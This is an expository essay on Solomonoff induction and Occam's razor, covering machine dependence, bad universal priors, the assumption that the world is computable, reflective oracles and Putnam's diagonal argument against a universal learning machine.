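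Some classifications of infinite sequences don't depend on the machine. A sequence counts as random if the complexity of its first N bits never falls more than some fixed amount below N. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) point out that this amount varies between machines, but that any sequence random for one machine is random for all.

One could therefore accept only those conclusions that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) applies this policy to a theory based on the same kind of prior. For example, on every universal machine, the probability of another 1 after n 1s approaches certainty as n grows. But this limit gives no forecast for the next symbol after ten 1s, because a 1 is more probable on some universal machines and a 0 on others.

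Sterkenburg observes that if we fix the data first and then choose the machines, the complexities of a particular sequence on two machines can differ by any amount, and the ratio of its probabilities can be arbitrarily large. Anyone who applies the razor is in this position, since she already has data and wants to know which hypothesis to prefer now.

### Neth's "gruesome" machine

Neth considers a sequence that begins with a row of 0s. In Python and other familiar languages, a program that prints only 0s is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s. One might hope that this difference explains why we should expect the next digit to be 0 and the next emerald to be green rather than grue.

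Neth answers that the comparison depends on which operations a language treats as basic. On what he calls a "gruesome" machine, 0s followed by 1s are simpler than 0s throughout. For example, a language might have only two printing commands. Command A prints a 0 during the first ten steps and a 1 afterwards, and command B does the opposite. A program that repeats A forever prints ten 0s and then 1s. A program that prints only 0s has to be longer, because it must count ten uses of A and then switch to B. Goodman had made the same point about "green" and "grue", each of which can be defined in terms of the other.

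*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a universal machine that prints a string of only 0s less often than any other string of the same length, which makes it the most complex string of that length. The paper treats such machines as artificial and expresses the hope that natural programming languages will roughly agree on complexity, but the convergence theorem also applies to the artificial machines.

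### How to build a bad universal prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give a general method for constructing such priors. Take a universal prior M and any lower semicomputable forecaster ρ, and form the mixture

q · M + q′ · ρ

where q and q′ are positive fractions that add up to at most 1. The result is another universal prior. It has the same weights as M, scaled down by q, except that ρ receives an extra q′. Every computable hypothesis still has a positive weight, and since a choice of weights is equivalent to a choice of machine, some universal machine produces the new prior.

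Suppose a natural prior gives ten 0s a probability of 1/8 and then gives another 0 a probability of 0.95. Mixing it in equal parts with the hypothesis "ten 0s, then 1s" produces a new prior that gives ten 0s a probability of 9/16 and then gives another 0 a probability of only 0.11. If another 0 does appear, the new predictor loses 3.2 bits at that step and the natural one loses 0.07. Yet the new predictor's total loss is only one bit higher, because it lost 2.2 bits less on the first ten symbols. A universal predictor can thus reverse the natural forecast at the step that matters with little difference in total loss.

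The method can also stop a universal predictor from learning anything for as long as we like. Suppose we mix M with a fair coin and give M a weight q of only 2⁻¹¹⁰. For the first 100 symbols, every forecast stays within 0.001 of 1/2, even if all the symbols are 0s. If M gives a long row of 0s a probability of about 1/1,000, M's share of the mixture overtakes the coin's after about 120 symbols, and by the 140th the predictor is almost certain that another 0 will follow. A smaller q would delay this further. In the same way, for any computable forecaster that gives every finite sequence a positive probability, we can construct a universal prior that matches its forecasts as closely as we like for any finite number of steps.

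A bad prior can do more harm to an agent than to a predictor. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it forecast, so the data eventually correct it, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior for it that gives most of its weight to a world where breaking a certain rule means never receiving any reward again. As long as the agent expects at least a small reward from obeying the rule, it obeys and never finds out whether the threat is real. In one of their examples, the rule makes the agent predict only a third of the bits correctly, although random guesses would get half right.

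### Background knowledge

Real forecasters have seen far more than ten symbols. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that only the first prior, before any observation, has to be free of personal experience. After that, the beliefs formed on one problem serve as the prior for the next. In one of their examples, Fred walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 and expects the next to be number 4. Scott already knows that the next house is number 5, so he takes more seriously the idea that the houses have prime numbers. He may still think it more likely that number 4 is missing, because of what he knows about other streets.

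A forecaster could therefore put everything she knows in front of the new data and predict how the combined sequence continues. If her background knowledge is a billion bits long, a 1,000-bit difference between two machines is tiny by comparison, and that knowledge may already have eliminated much of the difference.

But background knowledge can't correct odd predictions about the future that are built into a machine. A prior that assigns high probability to a pattern breaking at step eleven makes one bad forecast, then agrees with the natural prior once the data have ruled out the break. Another universal prior can assign high probability to a break just after the billionth bit and still fit the whole background as well as the natural prior does, so the background gives no reason to choose between them. For a machine fixed in advance, the invariance theorem limits the total extra loss, but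 the forecaster can't tell how much of it still lies ahead.

She also has to decide how to write her background knowledge as a sequence of bits. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, points out that joining separate records can add information that none of them contains, for instance if someone has sorted them.

### The search for a natural machine

Another reply is that some universal machines are more natural than others, and only their short programs should count as simple. Müller looked for a mathematical definition of naturalness. In his example, the bad machine needs one extra bit to imitate the natural one, while the natural machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one, because it has to be given the whole string that is built into the bad machine. He therefore proposed that a machine is unnatural if other machines need many extra bits to imitate it.

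To turn this idea into numbers, he defined a random walk from machine to machine. After reading one input bit, a universal machine treats the rest of its input as some machine would, possibly a different one. The walk moves to that machine, choosing the bit at random if both choices lead to universal machines. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, these shares could serve as weights. Unnatural machines would get small weights, and taking a weighted average of all the machines' priors would remove the need to choose one machine.

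Müller proved that the walk never settles down in this way. His proof uses an endless chain of universal machines, in which the first reads one bit, the second reads two, and so on. If a machine reads only 0s, it turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise, it turns into the next machine in the chain. The probability of moving to the next machine is 1/2 for the first machine, 3/4 for the second and 7/8 for the third, and the product of all these probabilities is about 0.29. A walk that enters the chain therefore has at least that chance of never leaving it. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

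The walk does settle down on some smaller collections of machines, but then someone has to choose the collection. Müller showed that if one collection works, so does any other obtained by relabelling its machines' outputs with a computable one-to-one rule. He thinks that, because of this ambiguity, no attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will succeed. For example, two records of the same box of gas can differ in complexity if one lists the particles' positions before their velocities and the other lists them after. His theorems cover only his own random walk, so his argument for this wider conclusion is plausible but not a proof.

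Leike and Hutter consider a simpler test that requires short translators in both directions between a proposed machine and a reference machine. This would exclude Müller's bad machine, but it leaves open which reference machine to use. It also might not exclude every dogmatic prior, because the translators in their construction are longer for more complicated rules, so a very simple rule such as "do nothing" could have a short one.

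Ebtekar and colleagues, who account for each person's background knowledge separately, suggest that people could agree on a reference machine as a "Schelling point", a choice each makes because they expect the others to make it too. Such an agreement would give everyone the same constants, but it would not show that hypotheses with short programs on the agreed machine are more likely to be true.

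### Averaging over machines

Young avoids choosing a single machine by averaging the priors of all universal machines, using weights he calls a hyperprior. When data arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight to the machines that gave them higher probability, so a forecaster can learn which machines to trust. Suppose the data are 1,000 separate sequences from the same source, and the machine that describes this source starts with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. The total extra loss is then at most 500 bits, or half a bit per sequence.

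However, Young proves that these averages are exactly the priors that Solomonoff's theory already allowed. It is easy to see that every average is a Solomonoff prior, because it gives some weight to every lower semicomputable hypothesis. For the converse, take any Solomonoff prior P and any average A over all the universal machines. A is itself lower semicomputable, so it has some weight within P. If we remove a small part δ of that weight and rescale the rest, we get another Solomonoff prior P′, and

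P = (1 − δ) · P′ + δ · A

This formula expresses P as an average over all universal machines, with nearly all the weight on the one that produces P′. P could be any Solomonoff prior, so even a gruesome one can be written as such an average.

Young acknowledges that his method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine. A forecaster can learn which machines to trust only if she starts with suitable weights, much as the learner who came to expect straight lines did so only because her prior already favoured them.

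### Accepting the choice as subjective

Rathmanner and Hutter call the universal prior "completely objective". In his later writings, however, Solomonoff no longer regarded the prior's dependence on the choice of machine as a flaw, and he recommended choosing a machine that reflects what the forecaster already knows.

This position is close to the subjectivist view of probability, which Sterkenburg traces to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. Subjectivists hold that rational people must have coherent probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule, but that rationality does not determine which probabilities they start with. Solomonoff's theory would add only that the prior must give every computable hypothesis some weight.

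The position is consistent, but it doesn't justify the razor to someone who doubts it. If forecasters may choose machines that reflect their own beliefs, someone who finds "ten 0s, then 1s" more natural than "always 0" may choose a machine that gives that pattern a shorter program than "always 0", and so expect a 1 after ten 0s.

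## The assumption that the world is computable

The convergence theorem requires the source of the data to be computable, whichever universal machine a forecaster chooses. If Sterkenburg is right that the theorem only restates this assumption, the theorem's value depends on whether the world is computable and on how badly the forecasts can fail if it isn't.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem requires that there be a program that takes any finite sequence of past bits and calculates the probability that the next bit is a 1, to any precision requested. The program doesn't have to calculate the bits themselves. For a fair coin, it only has to return 1/2 every time, even though the flips almost certainly form a sequence that no program can print. This is because there are only countably many programs, each prints at most one infinite sequence, and the coin produces any particular infinite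 sequence with probability zero.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, contrasts Solomonoff's assumption with a much stronger one, Zuse's thesis, which holds that a deterministic computation generates the universe. If this were true, coin flips would only look random. The convergence theorem doesn't depend on Zuse's thesis.

No finite record could refute Solomonoff's assumption, because for any n bits there is a program that contains them, prints them and then prints 0s forever. For the same reason, computability alone doesn't guarantee good forecasts over a finite record. If the source of a million bits has a million-bit code, the theorem allows M's total loss to be a million bits greater than that of someone who knows the source, and a forecaster who always gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 does no worse than that. Anyone who expects good forecasts within a million steps must also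 assume that the source has a code much shorter than a million bits. This is an assumption of simplicity, though it gets weaker as the data grow.

### Arguments that nature is computable

Rathmanner and Hutter write that the computable measures include "essentially any conceivable natural environment", and that every physical system we know of is computable. They appeal to the Church-Turing thesis, but that thesis concerns procedures that someone could follow step by step. The separate claim that computable laws govern all physical processes is usually called the physical Church-Turing thesis. A lump of radioactive material whose decay rate was an uncomputable number would refute the physical thesis but not the original, since atoms that decay at random are not following a procedure. When Hutter says that finding a non-computable physical system would overturn the Church-Turing thesis, he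 must mean the physical version.

The most confident defence comes from Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*. He cites the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any physical system that can exist in finite form. Özkural gives three reasons to believe that the probabilities in physics are computable:

- Finitely many numbers describe the state of a finite quantum system.
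- A quantum computer can simulate any local quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer.
- According to the Bekenstein bound, a region of finite size and energy has finite entropy, which limits how much information it can hold.

He concludes that the universal applicability of the convergence theorem has been "physically proven".

This goes too far, because a single number is enough to make a source uncomputable, as with a coin whose bias no program can calculate. Finite entropy doesn't exclude such a coin, since a flip has at most one bit of entropy whatever the bias. The physical evidence does suggest that nobody could ever learn much about the uncomputable part. Measuring the first k binary digits of a coin's bias takes roughly 4ᵏ flips, which for 20 digits is about a trillion. Physics therefore gives good grounds for the weaker claim that computable sources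 match physical ones as closely as anyone can measure.

Even this claim rests on induction. Physicists infer the laws of quantum mechanics from a limited number of experiments, and Schmidhuber argues that they accept their theories for their simplicity, since many alternatives fit the same data. If he is right, an argument from physics to computability already uses Occam's razor. Someone who trusts science may still find the argument reassuring, but it gives a doubter no independent reason to trust the razor.

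Schmidhuber also offers an argument that doesn't depend on physics. If the probabilities were not computable, he writes, we "could not even formally specify the environment". The halting probability is a counterexample, because one sentence defines it exactly but no program can print all its digits. Later in the paper, he defines formal describability more broadly, to include any sequence for which some program, possibly running forever, revises each digit only finitely many times. The halting probability meets this condition, so the argument supports a wider class of sources than Solomonoff's.

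Schmidhuber concludes from this wider class that Occam's razor is "a natural by-product of a computability assumption". He assumes that our future is one of the countably many describable futures and that a program can approximate their probabilities in a certain way. Under these assumptions, the most probable futures have short descriptions. This is another version of the counting argument and has the same weakness, since it doesn't determine which of two rival futures is more probable.

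Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, doesn't assume that there is an external world. His only postulate is that universal induction determines the objective chances of what an observer will experience next, given the observer's memory and present observations. From this he derives that observers will seem to live in an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. Computability is now a conclusion, but the postulate includes the universal prior, which favors short descriptions, so someone who doubts the razor would first have to accept it as a law of nature. Müller wants the theory to be judged by its predictions, as other physical theories are, and he reports that it yields some basic features of quantum theory. Physicists already knew these features, so they are weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be.

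### Limits on calculation and limits on nature

In 1985 the statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, to his knowledge, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". Sterkenburg, who quotes him, considers the physical Church-Turing thesis hard to evaluate. In his 2016 paper, Sterkenburg made a more basic objection. Computability describes what we can calculate, and he sees little reason to treat it as a constraint on what can exist. He adds that decades of debate about computability in nature have not supported this, and cites a survey of that debate by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini.

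These two remarks show that the advocates have to argue for the assumption, and that our own inability to calculate something isn't an argument for it. They don't show that anything in nature is uncomputable. Sterkenburg finds it more natural to apply the restriction to methods of prediction, since people can only use methods they can carry out.

### A bound for uncomputable sources

The convergence theorem gives no finite bound for an uncomputable source μ, but we can still compare M with μ indirectly, through any computable hypothesis ν. By the regret bound, M's total loss exceeds ν's by at most the length of ν's code, apart from a constant. On average, ν's total loss over n steps exceeds μ's by an amount called the divergence of μ from ν. Adding the two gives

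M's expected excess loss over μ in n steps ≤ code length of ν + divergence of μ from ν in n steps

Hutter derives this bound for the case where ν is a mixture, such as Laplace's rule, but the same reasoning works for any computable ν. If μ is computable, we can choose ν = μ. The divergence is then zero, and the bound reduces to Solomonoff's theorem.

Suppose again that a coin has an uncomputable bias, this time close to 1/2. Let ν be a coin whose bias has the same first ten binary digits, followed by 0s. Specifying these digits takes 10 bits. The two biases differ by less than 1/1,024, which adds less than 3 bits of expected loss over a million flips. M's expected excess loss is therefore at most about 13 bits, plus a constant. For four million flips we would use an eleventh digit, so the bound grows by about one bit each time the number of flips quadruples. This works because, as Rathmanner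 and Hutter point out, there are computable numbers arbitrarily close to every uncomputable one.

If some computable forecaster's divergence grows more slowly than n, M's average excess loss per step approaches zero. This guarantee is weaker than convergence, since M may keep making errors forever as long as they become rare enough. But it also requires a weaker assumption, that the world is close to computable on average.

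### Three uncomputable sequences

The bound also applies to sources that produce one fixed sequence, for which M's excess loss is its total loss. The resulting guarantees range from excellent to useless.

To build the halting sequence, we number all programs in order of length and write a 1 for each program that halts and a 0 for each that runs forever. No program can print this sequence. But to work out its first 2²⁰ entries, slightly over a million, we only need to know how many of the first 2²⁰ programs halt. We run them all in parallel until that many have halted, and then we know the rest never will.

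Specifying the count takes 21 bits, and specifying the exponent 20 takes about 10 more. A program of about 30 bits plus some fixed instructions can therefore compute the sequence that has these entries followed by 0s forever. If we use this sequence as ν, the divergence is zero for the first 2²⁰ steps, so M loses at most about 30 bits plus a constant. A forecaster who always assigns probability 1/2 loses more than a million bits over the same steps.

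For a longer stretch of the sequence we choose another ν. Each doubling of the length adds little more than one bit, so the total grows roughly like log n. It never stops growing, because the probability M assigns to the beginnings of any uncomputable sequence falls towards zero as they get longer.

Chaitin's Omega is the halting probability. We can use its first 20 binary digits to work out which programs of up to 20 bits halt. We run all programs to estimate Omega from below, until the estimate reaches the number given by those digits. If a program of at most 20 bits halted after that, it would add at least 2⁻²⁰, and the estimate would exceed Omega.

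The first 20 digits of Omega determine about two million entries of the halting sequence. Omega encodes this information so compactly that every ν that predicts its first n digits correctly has a code of about n bits. As a result, M does hardly better on these digits than a forecaster who always gives probability 1/2.

There is a sequence that continues, at every step, with a bit to which M gives a probability below 1/2. The less likely bit always has such a probability, because M's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. M's log loss is therefore more than one bit at every step, and more than n bits over n steps.

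M's total loss can't be much more than n, however. A fair coin is one of the hypotheses in M, and it loses exactly n bits on any sequence of n bits. If the coin's code has 10 bits, M's total loss is at most n + 10. M can therefore give the actual bit a probability below 1/4 at no more than 10 steps, since it loses over one bit more than the coin at each of them. In the long run its forecasts approach 1/2, so an opponent who knows every forecast can keep M from doing better than the coin but can't make it do much worse.

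None of these sequences is computable, yet M predicts the halting sequence very well and the other two no better than chance. M's success on a single sequence depends on whether the sequence's initial segments have programs much shorter than themselves. For fixed data, meeting this condition is nearly the same as being simple, so M's low loss on such data gives no reason to expect that the data we meet will be simple.

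### Adding an oracle

Suppose nature contains a hypercomputer, a device that can solve problems no Turing machine can. A forecaster could allow for this by giving every program access to an oracle, an imaginary component that answers whether any ordinary program halts. There are still countably many programs, so she can form a mixture over the hypotheses they define. These include all the ordinary programs, which ignore the oracle, so on data from computable sources the new mixture's loss exceeds M's by at most a constant number of bits.

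The new mixture predicts all three kinds of sequence. With the oracle, a program can print the halting sequence or Omega, or calculate M's forecasts accurately enough to find a bit with probability below 1/2 at each step.

But Putnam's argument applies again, so no program with this oracle can calculate the new mixture's forecasts. Programs that use the oracle also have a new halting sequence and a new Omega. A stronger oracle would handle these, but the same problem would return with a still larger mixture. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the obstacle persists for every deterministic oracle. Schmidhuber's wider priors lead to a similar result. Among the sequences that a program can settle digit by digit, he found "Super Omegas" that are even more random than Omega.

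Each oracle comes with its own convergence theorem, which holds if the world is computable with that oracle's help. These theorems are all equally valid, and they don't help us decide how powerful an oracle to allow. Özkural argues that we need no oracle, because a hypercomputer would require infinite memory or infinite speed, and therefore infinite entropy and energy. This is a reasonable argument for using only ordinary programs, but it relies on current physics rather than the theory of prediction.

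### Worlds that contain the predictor

The sequence that defies M could arise in a world that contains a Solomonoff predictor and an opponent who reads its forecasts. Even without an opponent, if the data depend on M's forecasts, as prices would in a market where traders used M, their source is usually not among M's hypotheses. M's probability for a whole sequence can be approximated from below, by estimates that never fall, but its forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, M(xb)/M(x). As the estimates of both improve, the ratio might fall from 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and then rise to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. No program can approximate all of M's forecasts from below.

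A similar difficulty in game theory is called the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player uses Bayes' rule to learn to predict the other. To be sure of learning, each needs a prior that gives some weight to the other's actual strategy, which depends on the other's prior. If both consider only computable strategies, the best replies to their beliefs may not be computable, and then neither has given any weight to the strategy the other actually uses.

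*Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced an oracle that avoids this regress by sometimes answering at random. Given a machine, a history and a threshold, the oracle returns whether the machine's probability of printing a 1 next is above or below the threshold. The machine may itself call the oracle. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may randomise its answer.

For example, suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine will print a 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gives the same answer, that answer is wrong. But if it answers yes or no with equal probability, the machine prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly at that threshold.

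If a machine might run forever without printing anything, the oracle also divides the missing probability between 0 and 1, so every machine defines a proper probability measure. Kusum describes a predictor that dominates all these measures and whose forecasts can be calculated with the oracle. Unlike M, this predictor belongs to its own class in a useful sense, because the class also contains any hypothesis that a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts.

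The opponent from the earlier example can now ask the oracle whether the predictor gives a 1 more than 1/2, and do the opposite. This opponent is one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the forecasts must converge to the opponent's true probabilities. The forecasts can't converge while the predictor favours either bit, because the opponent then always chooses the other one. From some step on, the predictor must therefore give exactly 1/2, and the oracle then answers the opponent at random. The predictor still loses one bit per step, as would someone who knew the true probabilities.

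*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. It constructs a class of strategies that contains all computable strategies and the best replies to every reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with these beliefs come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain much by changing strategy alone. In an unknown game, players reach the same result with Thompson sampling, repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting as if it were true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies reflective oracles, and a new variant of them, to agents that predict their own actions.

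This method also helps when only part of the data follows a computable rule. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Kusum reports a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that M can fail to learn even this rule, although the rescaled version of M does learn it. For the reflective predictor, Kusum considers a hypothesis that applies the rule at even steps and copies the predictor's own forecasts at odd steps. This hypothesis belongs to the class, so if its code has 60 bits, the predictor loses at most 60 bits more than the hypothesis does. The two have identical losses at odd steps, and the hypothesis loses nothing at even steps. The predictor therefore loses at most 60 bits in total at even steps, whatever the odd-numbered bits are.

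Reflective oracles are less powerful than halting oracles. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that a program can approximate one of them in the limit, with estimates that may go up and down before they settle. Its random answers prevent anyone from using it to decide which programs halt. But this weakness also means that an opponent with a halting oracle could calculate the predictor's forecasts and defy them. The guarantees hold only if everything in the world, including the other players, is computable with the same reflective oracle.

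## Solomonoff prediction as the best way to combine predictors

Someone who doubts that nature is computable can still accept that her own prediction methods are. A method has to specify how to work out each forecast, and by the Church-Turing thesis a computer could then carry it out. She can therefore aim for an optimal predictor, which does nearly as well as any other method she could have used, whatever the data. A reliable predictor, one that converges to the true probabilities, would require an assumption about the source of the data. If the data contain no pattern that any method could detect, an optimal predictor fails too, but no other method would have done much better.

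The regret bound seems to provide such a predictor, because it holds on every sequence.

### Reichenbach's vindication of induction

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction in this way in the 1930s. In a passage Sterkenburg quotes, Reichenbach compares us to a blind man lost in the mountains, who feels his way along a path with a stick. The man doesn't know whether the path ends at a precipice, but if he can get out at all, he will do it by feeling his way along the path.

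Reichenbach's method, which Carnap later named the straight rule, estimates that the long-run proportion of 1s will equal the proportion observed so far. After seven 1s in ten symbols, the estimate is 0.7. If the proportion eventually settles to a limit, the straight rule will find it. Reichenbach argued that no method could succeed if there is no limit. The straight rule therefore succeeds if any method does.

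Both halves of the argument have problems. Many other rules find the limit too, including one that estimates 0.9 for the first million symbols and then switches to the straight rule. And a method can succeed where no limit exists. If a sequence runs one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on, doubling each time, the proportion of 1s swings between about one third and two thirds forever, yet anyone who has spotted the pattern can predict every symbol.

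Reichenbach replied that a method which predicts such a sequence well has a high proportion of correct predictions. The straight rule, applied to that record, would recommend trusting the method. But this applies the rule both to the data and to the records of other methods, and Sterkenburg doubts that one can combine the two uses in a way that yields the promised guarantee. He still thinks that following whichever methods have succeeded so far is a powerful idea.

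### Schurz's meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has built his theory of meta-induction on that idea. In a preprint, Sterkenburg (2018) describes it as a refinement of Reichenbach's proposal. A meta-inductivist bases her own predictions on the predictions and track records of all the methods accessible to her. The simplest version, according to Schurz's *In Search for Optimal Methods* (2023), is to imitate the method that has predicted best so far.

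Imitating the best can go badly wrong. Suppose the accessible methods are "always 1" and "always 0", and the imitator follows "always 1" when they are tied. If the data are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, she starts by guessing 1 and is wrong. Now "always 0" is ahead, so she guesses 0 and is wrong again, which restores the tie. She is wrong at every step, although each method she imitates is right half the time.

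A better meta-inductivist combines the methods, giving more weight to those with better records. She must also be allowed to give probabilities between 0 and 1. If she had to guess 0 or 1 by a fixed rule, some sequence would make every guess wrong, and on that sequence either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time.

Schurz summarises his two-step case for induction in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024). He first proves mathematically, without relying on experience, that meta-induction is optimal. He then observes that ordinary inductive methods have the best track record so far, so a meta-inductivist should now favour them. This appeal to past success avoids the circularity that Hume feared, because the first step gives the reason for following track records.

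Computer scientists study the same task under the name "prediction with expert advice", where an expert is any source of forecasts. The Bayesian mixture is a solution when the penalty is log loss. Sterkenburg notes that an optimal method for other penalties must update the weights differently, if optimality is attainable at all.

### Two forecasters and five days of weather

The mixture's forecast is the weighted average of the forecasts in the pool. After each outcome, Bayes' rule still multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave the outcome, divided by the probability the mixture gave it. But the weights no longer have to represent belief in any hypothesis. They can measure how well each predictor has done, starting from some initial weight.

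Suppose a barometer gives rain a probability of 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.2 when it is high, while an almanac gives 0.5 every day. The two predictors start with equal weights.

| Day | Barometer's probability of rain | Almanac's probability of rain | Barometer's weight | Mixture's probability of rain | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | rain |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.32 | dry |
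| 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 | dry |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.65 | rain |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 | dry |

On day 1 the barometer gave rain a probability of 0.8 and the mixture gave it 0.65, so the barometer's weight rose by a factor of 1.23. It lost nearly all the weight it had gained after its bad forecast on day 3. Over the five days, the barometer's total loss was 3.6 bits, the almanac's was 5.0 and the mixture's was 4.1. However long the experiment lasts, the mixture's total loss can't exceed the better forecaster's by more than 1 bit.

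Neither forecaster has to know the true chance of rain. Sterkenburg gives the example of a pool of coins, each with a fixed bias, used to predict data in which every bit depends on the one before. No coin in the pool is the true source, so the consistency theorem doesn't apply. One of the coins may still predict fairly well, and if so, the mixture will do almost as well.

Sterkenburg points out, however, that the mixture does not always converge to the right answers on a sequence when some predictor in the pool does. The optimality bound concerns total loss. If a predictor's loss at step n is about 1/n, its forecasts converge, but its total loss grows without limit. The bound would allow the mixture to accumulate a similar total through bad forecasts that never stop but become ever rarer.

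### Putting every computable predictor in the pool

A universally optimal predictor would need a pool containing every possible method. If every method is computable, the pool is countable, so each method can have a positive starting weight. The mixture would then have bounded regret against any method anyone could propose. Solomonoff asked for something close to this in 1964, a model "at least as good as any other that may be proposed".

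Sterkenburg finds it plausible that all prediction methods are computable but notes that the Church-Turing thesis doesn't quite imply it. The thesis covers methods given by explicit instructions, but a forecaster could instead consult some process in the world. During the 2010 football World Cup, for example, many people followed the predictions of Paul, an octopus who picked winners by choosing between two food containers. Whether Paul counts as a computable method depends on what natural processes can do, a question the appeal to optimality was supposed to avoid. One can exclude such cases by requiring a method to come with instructions.

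A more serious difficulty is that the mixture over all computable predictors is not itself computable, so it doesn't count as a method by the standard used to define the pool.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no cleverer construction can avoid this. Sterkenburg traces the argument and its consequences in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define the degree to which evidence confirms a prediction. Putnam reasoned that if such a definition existed, a machine could follow it and would be the "cleverest possible" learner. That machine would have to be computable itself and eventually detect every computable pattern.

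The simplest form of the proof uses the construction that ruled out a computable mixture over all computable measures. Given any computable predictor, we build a sequence by choosing at each step a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. This sequence is computable, so another computable predictor gets every bit right, and the first predictor's regret relative to it grows without limit.

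The missed pattern can be very simple, as Laplace's rule shows. The rule starts by giving 0 and 1 equal probability. If we write 0 whenever there is a tie, the rule next gives 1 a probability of only 1/3, so we write 1, the less probable digit. This makes the probabilities equal again, and repeating these steps produces the alternating sequence 010101….

We could repair this failure by mixing Laplace's rule in equal parts with a predictor that is certain of 010101…. The mixture assigns a probability of only 1/4 to a 1 at the first step, so the construction now starts with a 1. This eliminates the added predictor, and the full sequence is 1001010101…. Each further repair yields a new computable predictor, which fails on a new sequence.

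Carnap did not accept that a good method must detect every computable pattern. One of Putnam's examples was the hypothesis that the objects in prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, and that any adequate theory of those methods must therefore allow for it.

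Putnam also believed that his argument counted only against methods like Carnap's. He described a rival method that accepts the earliest proposed hypothesis that still fits the data. If anyone proposes the true computable hypothesis, this method will eventually accept and keep it. Kelly, Juhl and Glymour objected in 1994 that the method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses, and that no program can supply exactly the computable ones. Sterkenburg adds that a Bayesian could draw on the same supply. Once we specify how the hypotheses arise, both approaches become fixed methods, so the diagonal argument applies to both. He concludes that either science can't discover some computable patterns or science itself is not computable, and that both sound dubious.

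### Why the Solomonoff-Levin construction doesn't escape

Levin's enlarged class of hypotheses seems to avoid this problem, and it has a precedent in the theory of computation. No program can list all computable functions that return a value for every input, because we could then define a new one whose value at n is one more than the nth function's value at n. But a program can list all programs, including those that sometimes run forever. Universal machines exist because the same argument fails for this longer list, where the nth program may have no value at n to which we could add one.

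The class of lower semicomputable semimeasures has the same advantage. M belongs to it and has bounded regret against every other member. If we could regard its members as all the possible prediction methods, M would itself be a prediction method and would be universally optimal.

However, a predictor produces forecasts, and no program can approximate all of M's forecasts from below. Leike and Hutter (2015) first proved this in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. Their proof uses the fact that M can fail to learn the rule that every even-numbered bit repeats the one before. If a program could approximate M's forecasts from below, the class would contain a hypothesis that copies those forecasts at odd steps and applies the rule at even steps. By dominance, M's extra loss at even steps would stay bounded, so M would learn the rule, which is a contradiction.

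Sterkenburg found a shorter proof that is essentially Putnam's original argument. Suppose a program could approximate M's forecasts from below. We use it to look for a run of 1s after which M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. Such a run exists, because "always 1" is computable and M learns it. The search will find one, because an estimate from below that exceeds 1/2 guarantees that the true value does too. We write down that run and then a 0. Next we search for a further run of 1s after which M again gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, write it down, and add another 0.

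Repeating these steps forever might give twenty 1s, a 0, thirty 1s, a 0 and so on. A program finds the length of every run, so the sequence is computable and M's total loss on it must be finite. But M gives each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, so it loses more than one bit every time. This contradiction shows that no program can approximate all of M's forecasts from below.

A program can still approximate M's forecasts in the limit, with estimates that may rise and fall before they settle. Leike and Hutter compare this to an algorithm that one can stop at any time for a provisional answer of unknown quality. Solomonoff's rescaled version of M is no easier to approximate. Removing the contribution of programs that stop producing output makes approximation harder, because on some universal machines even the resulting probabilities of sequences cannot be approximated in the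 limit.

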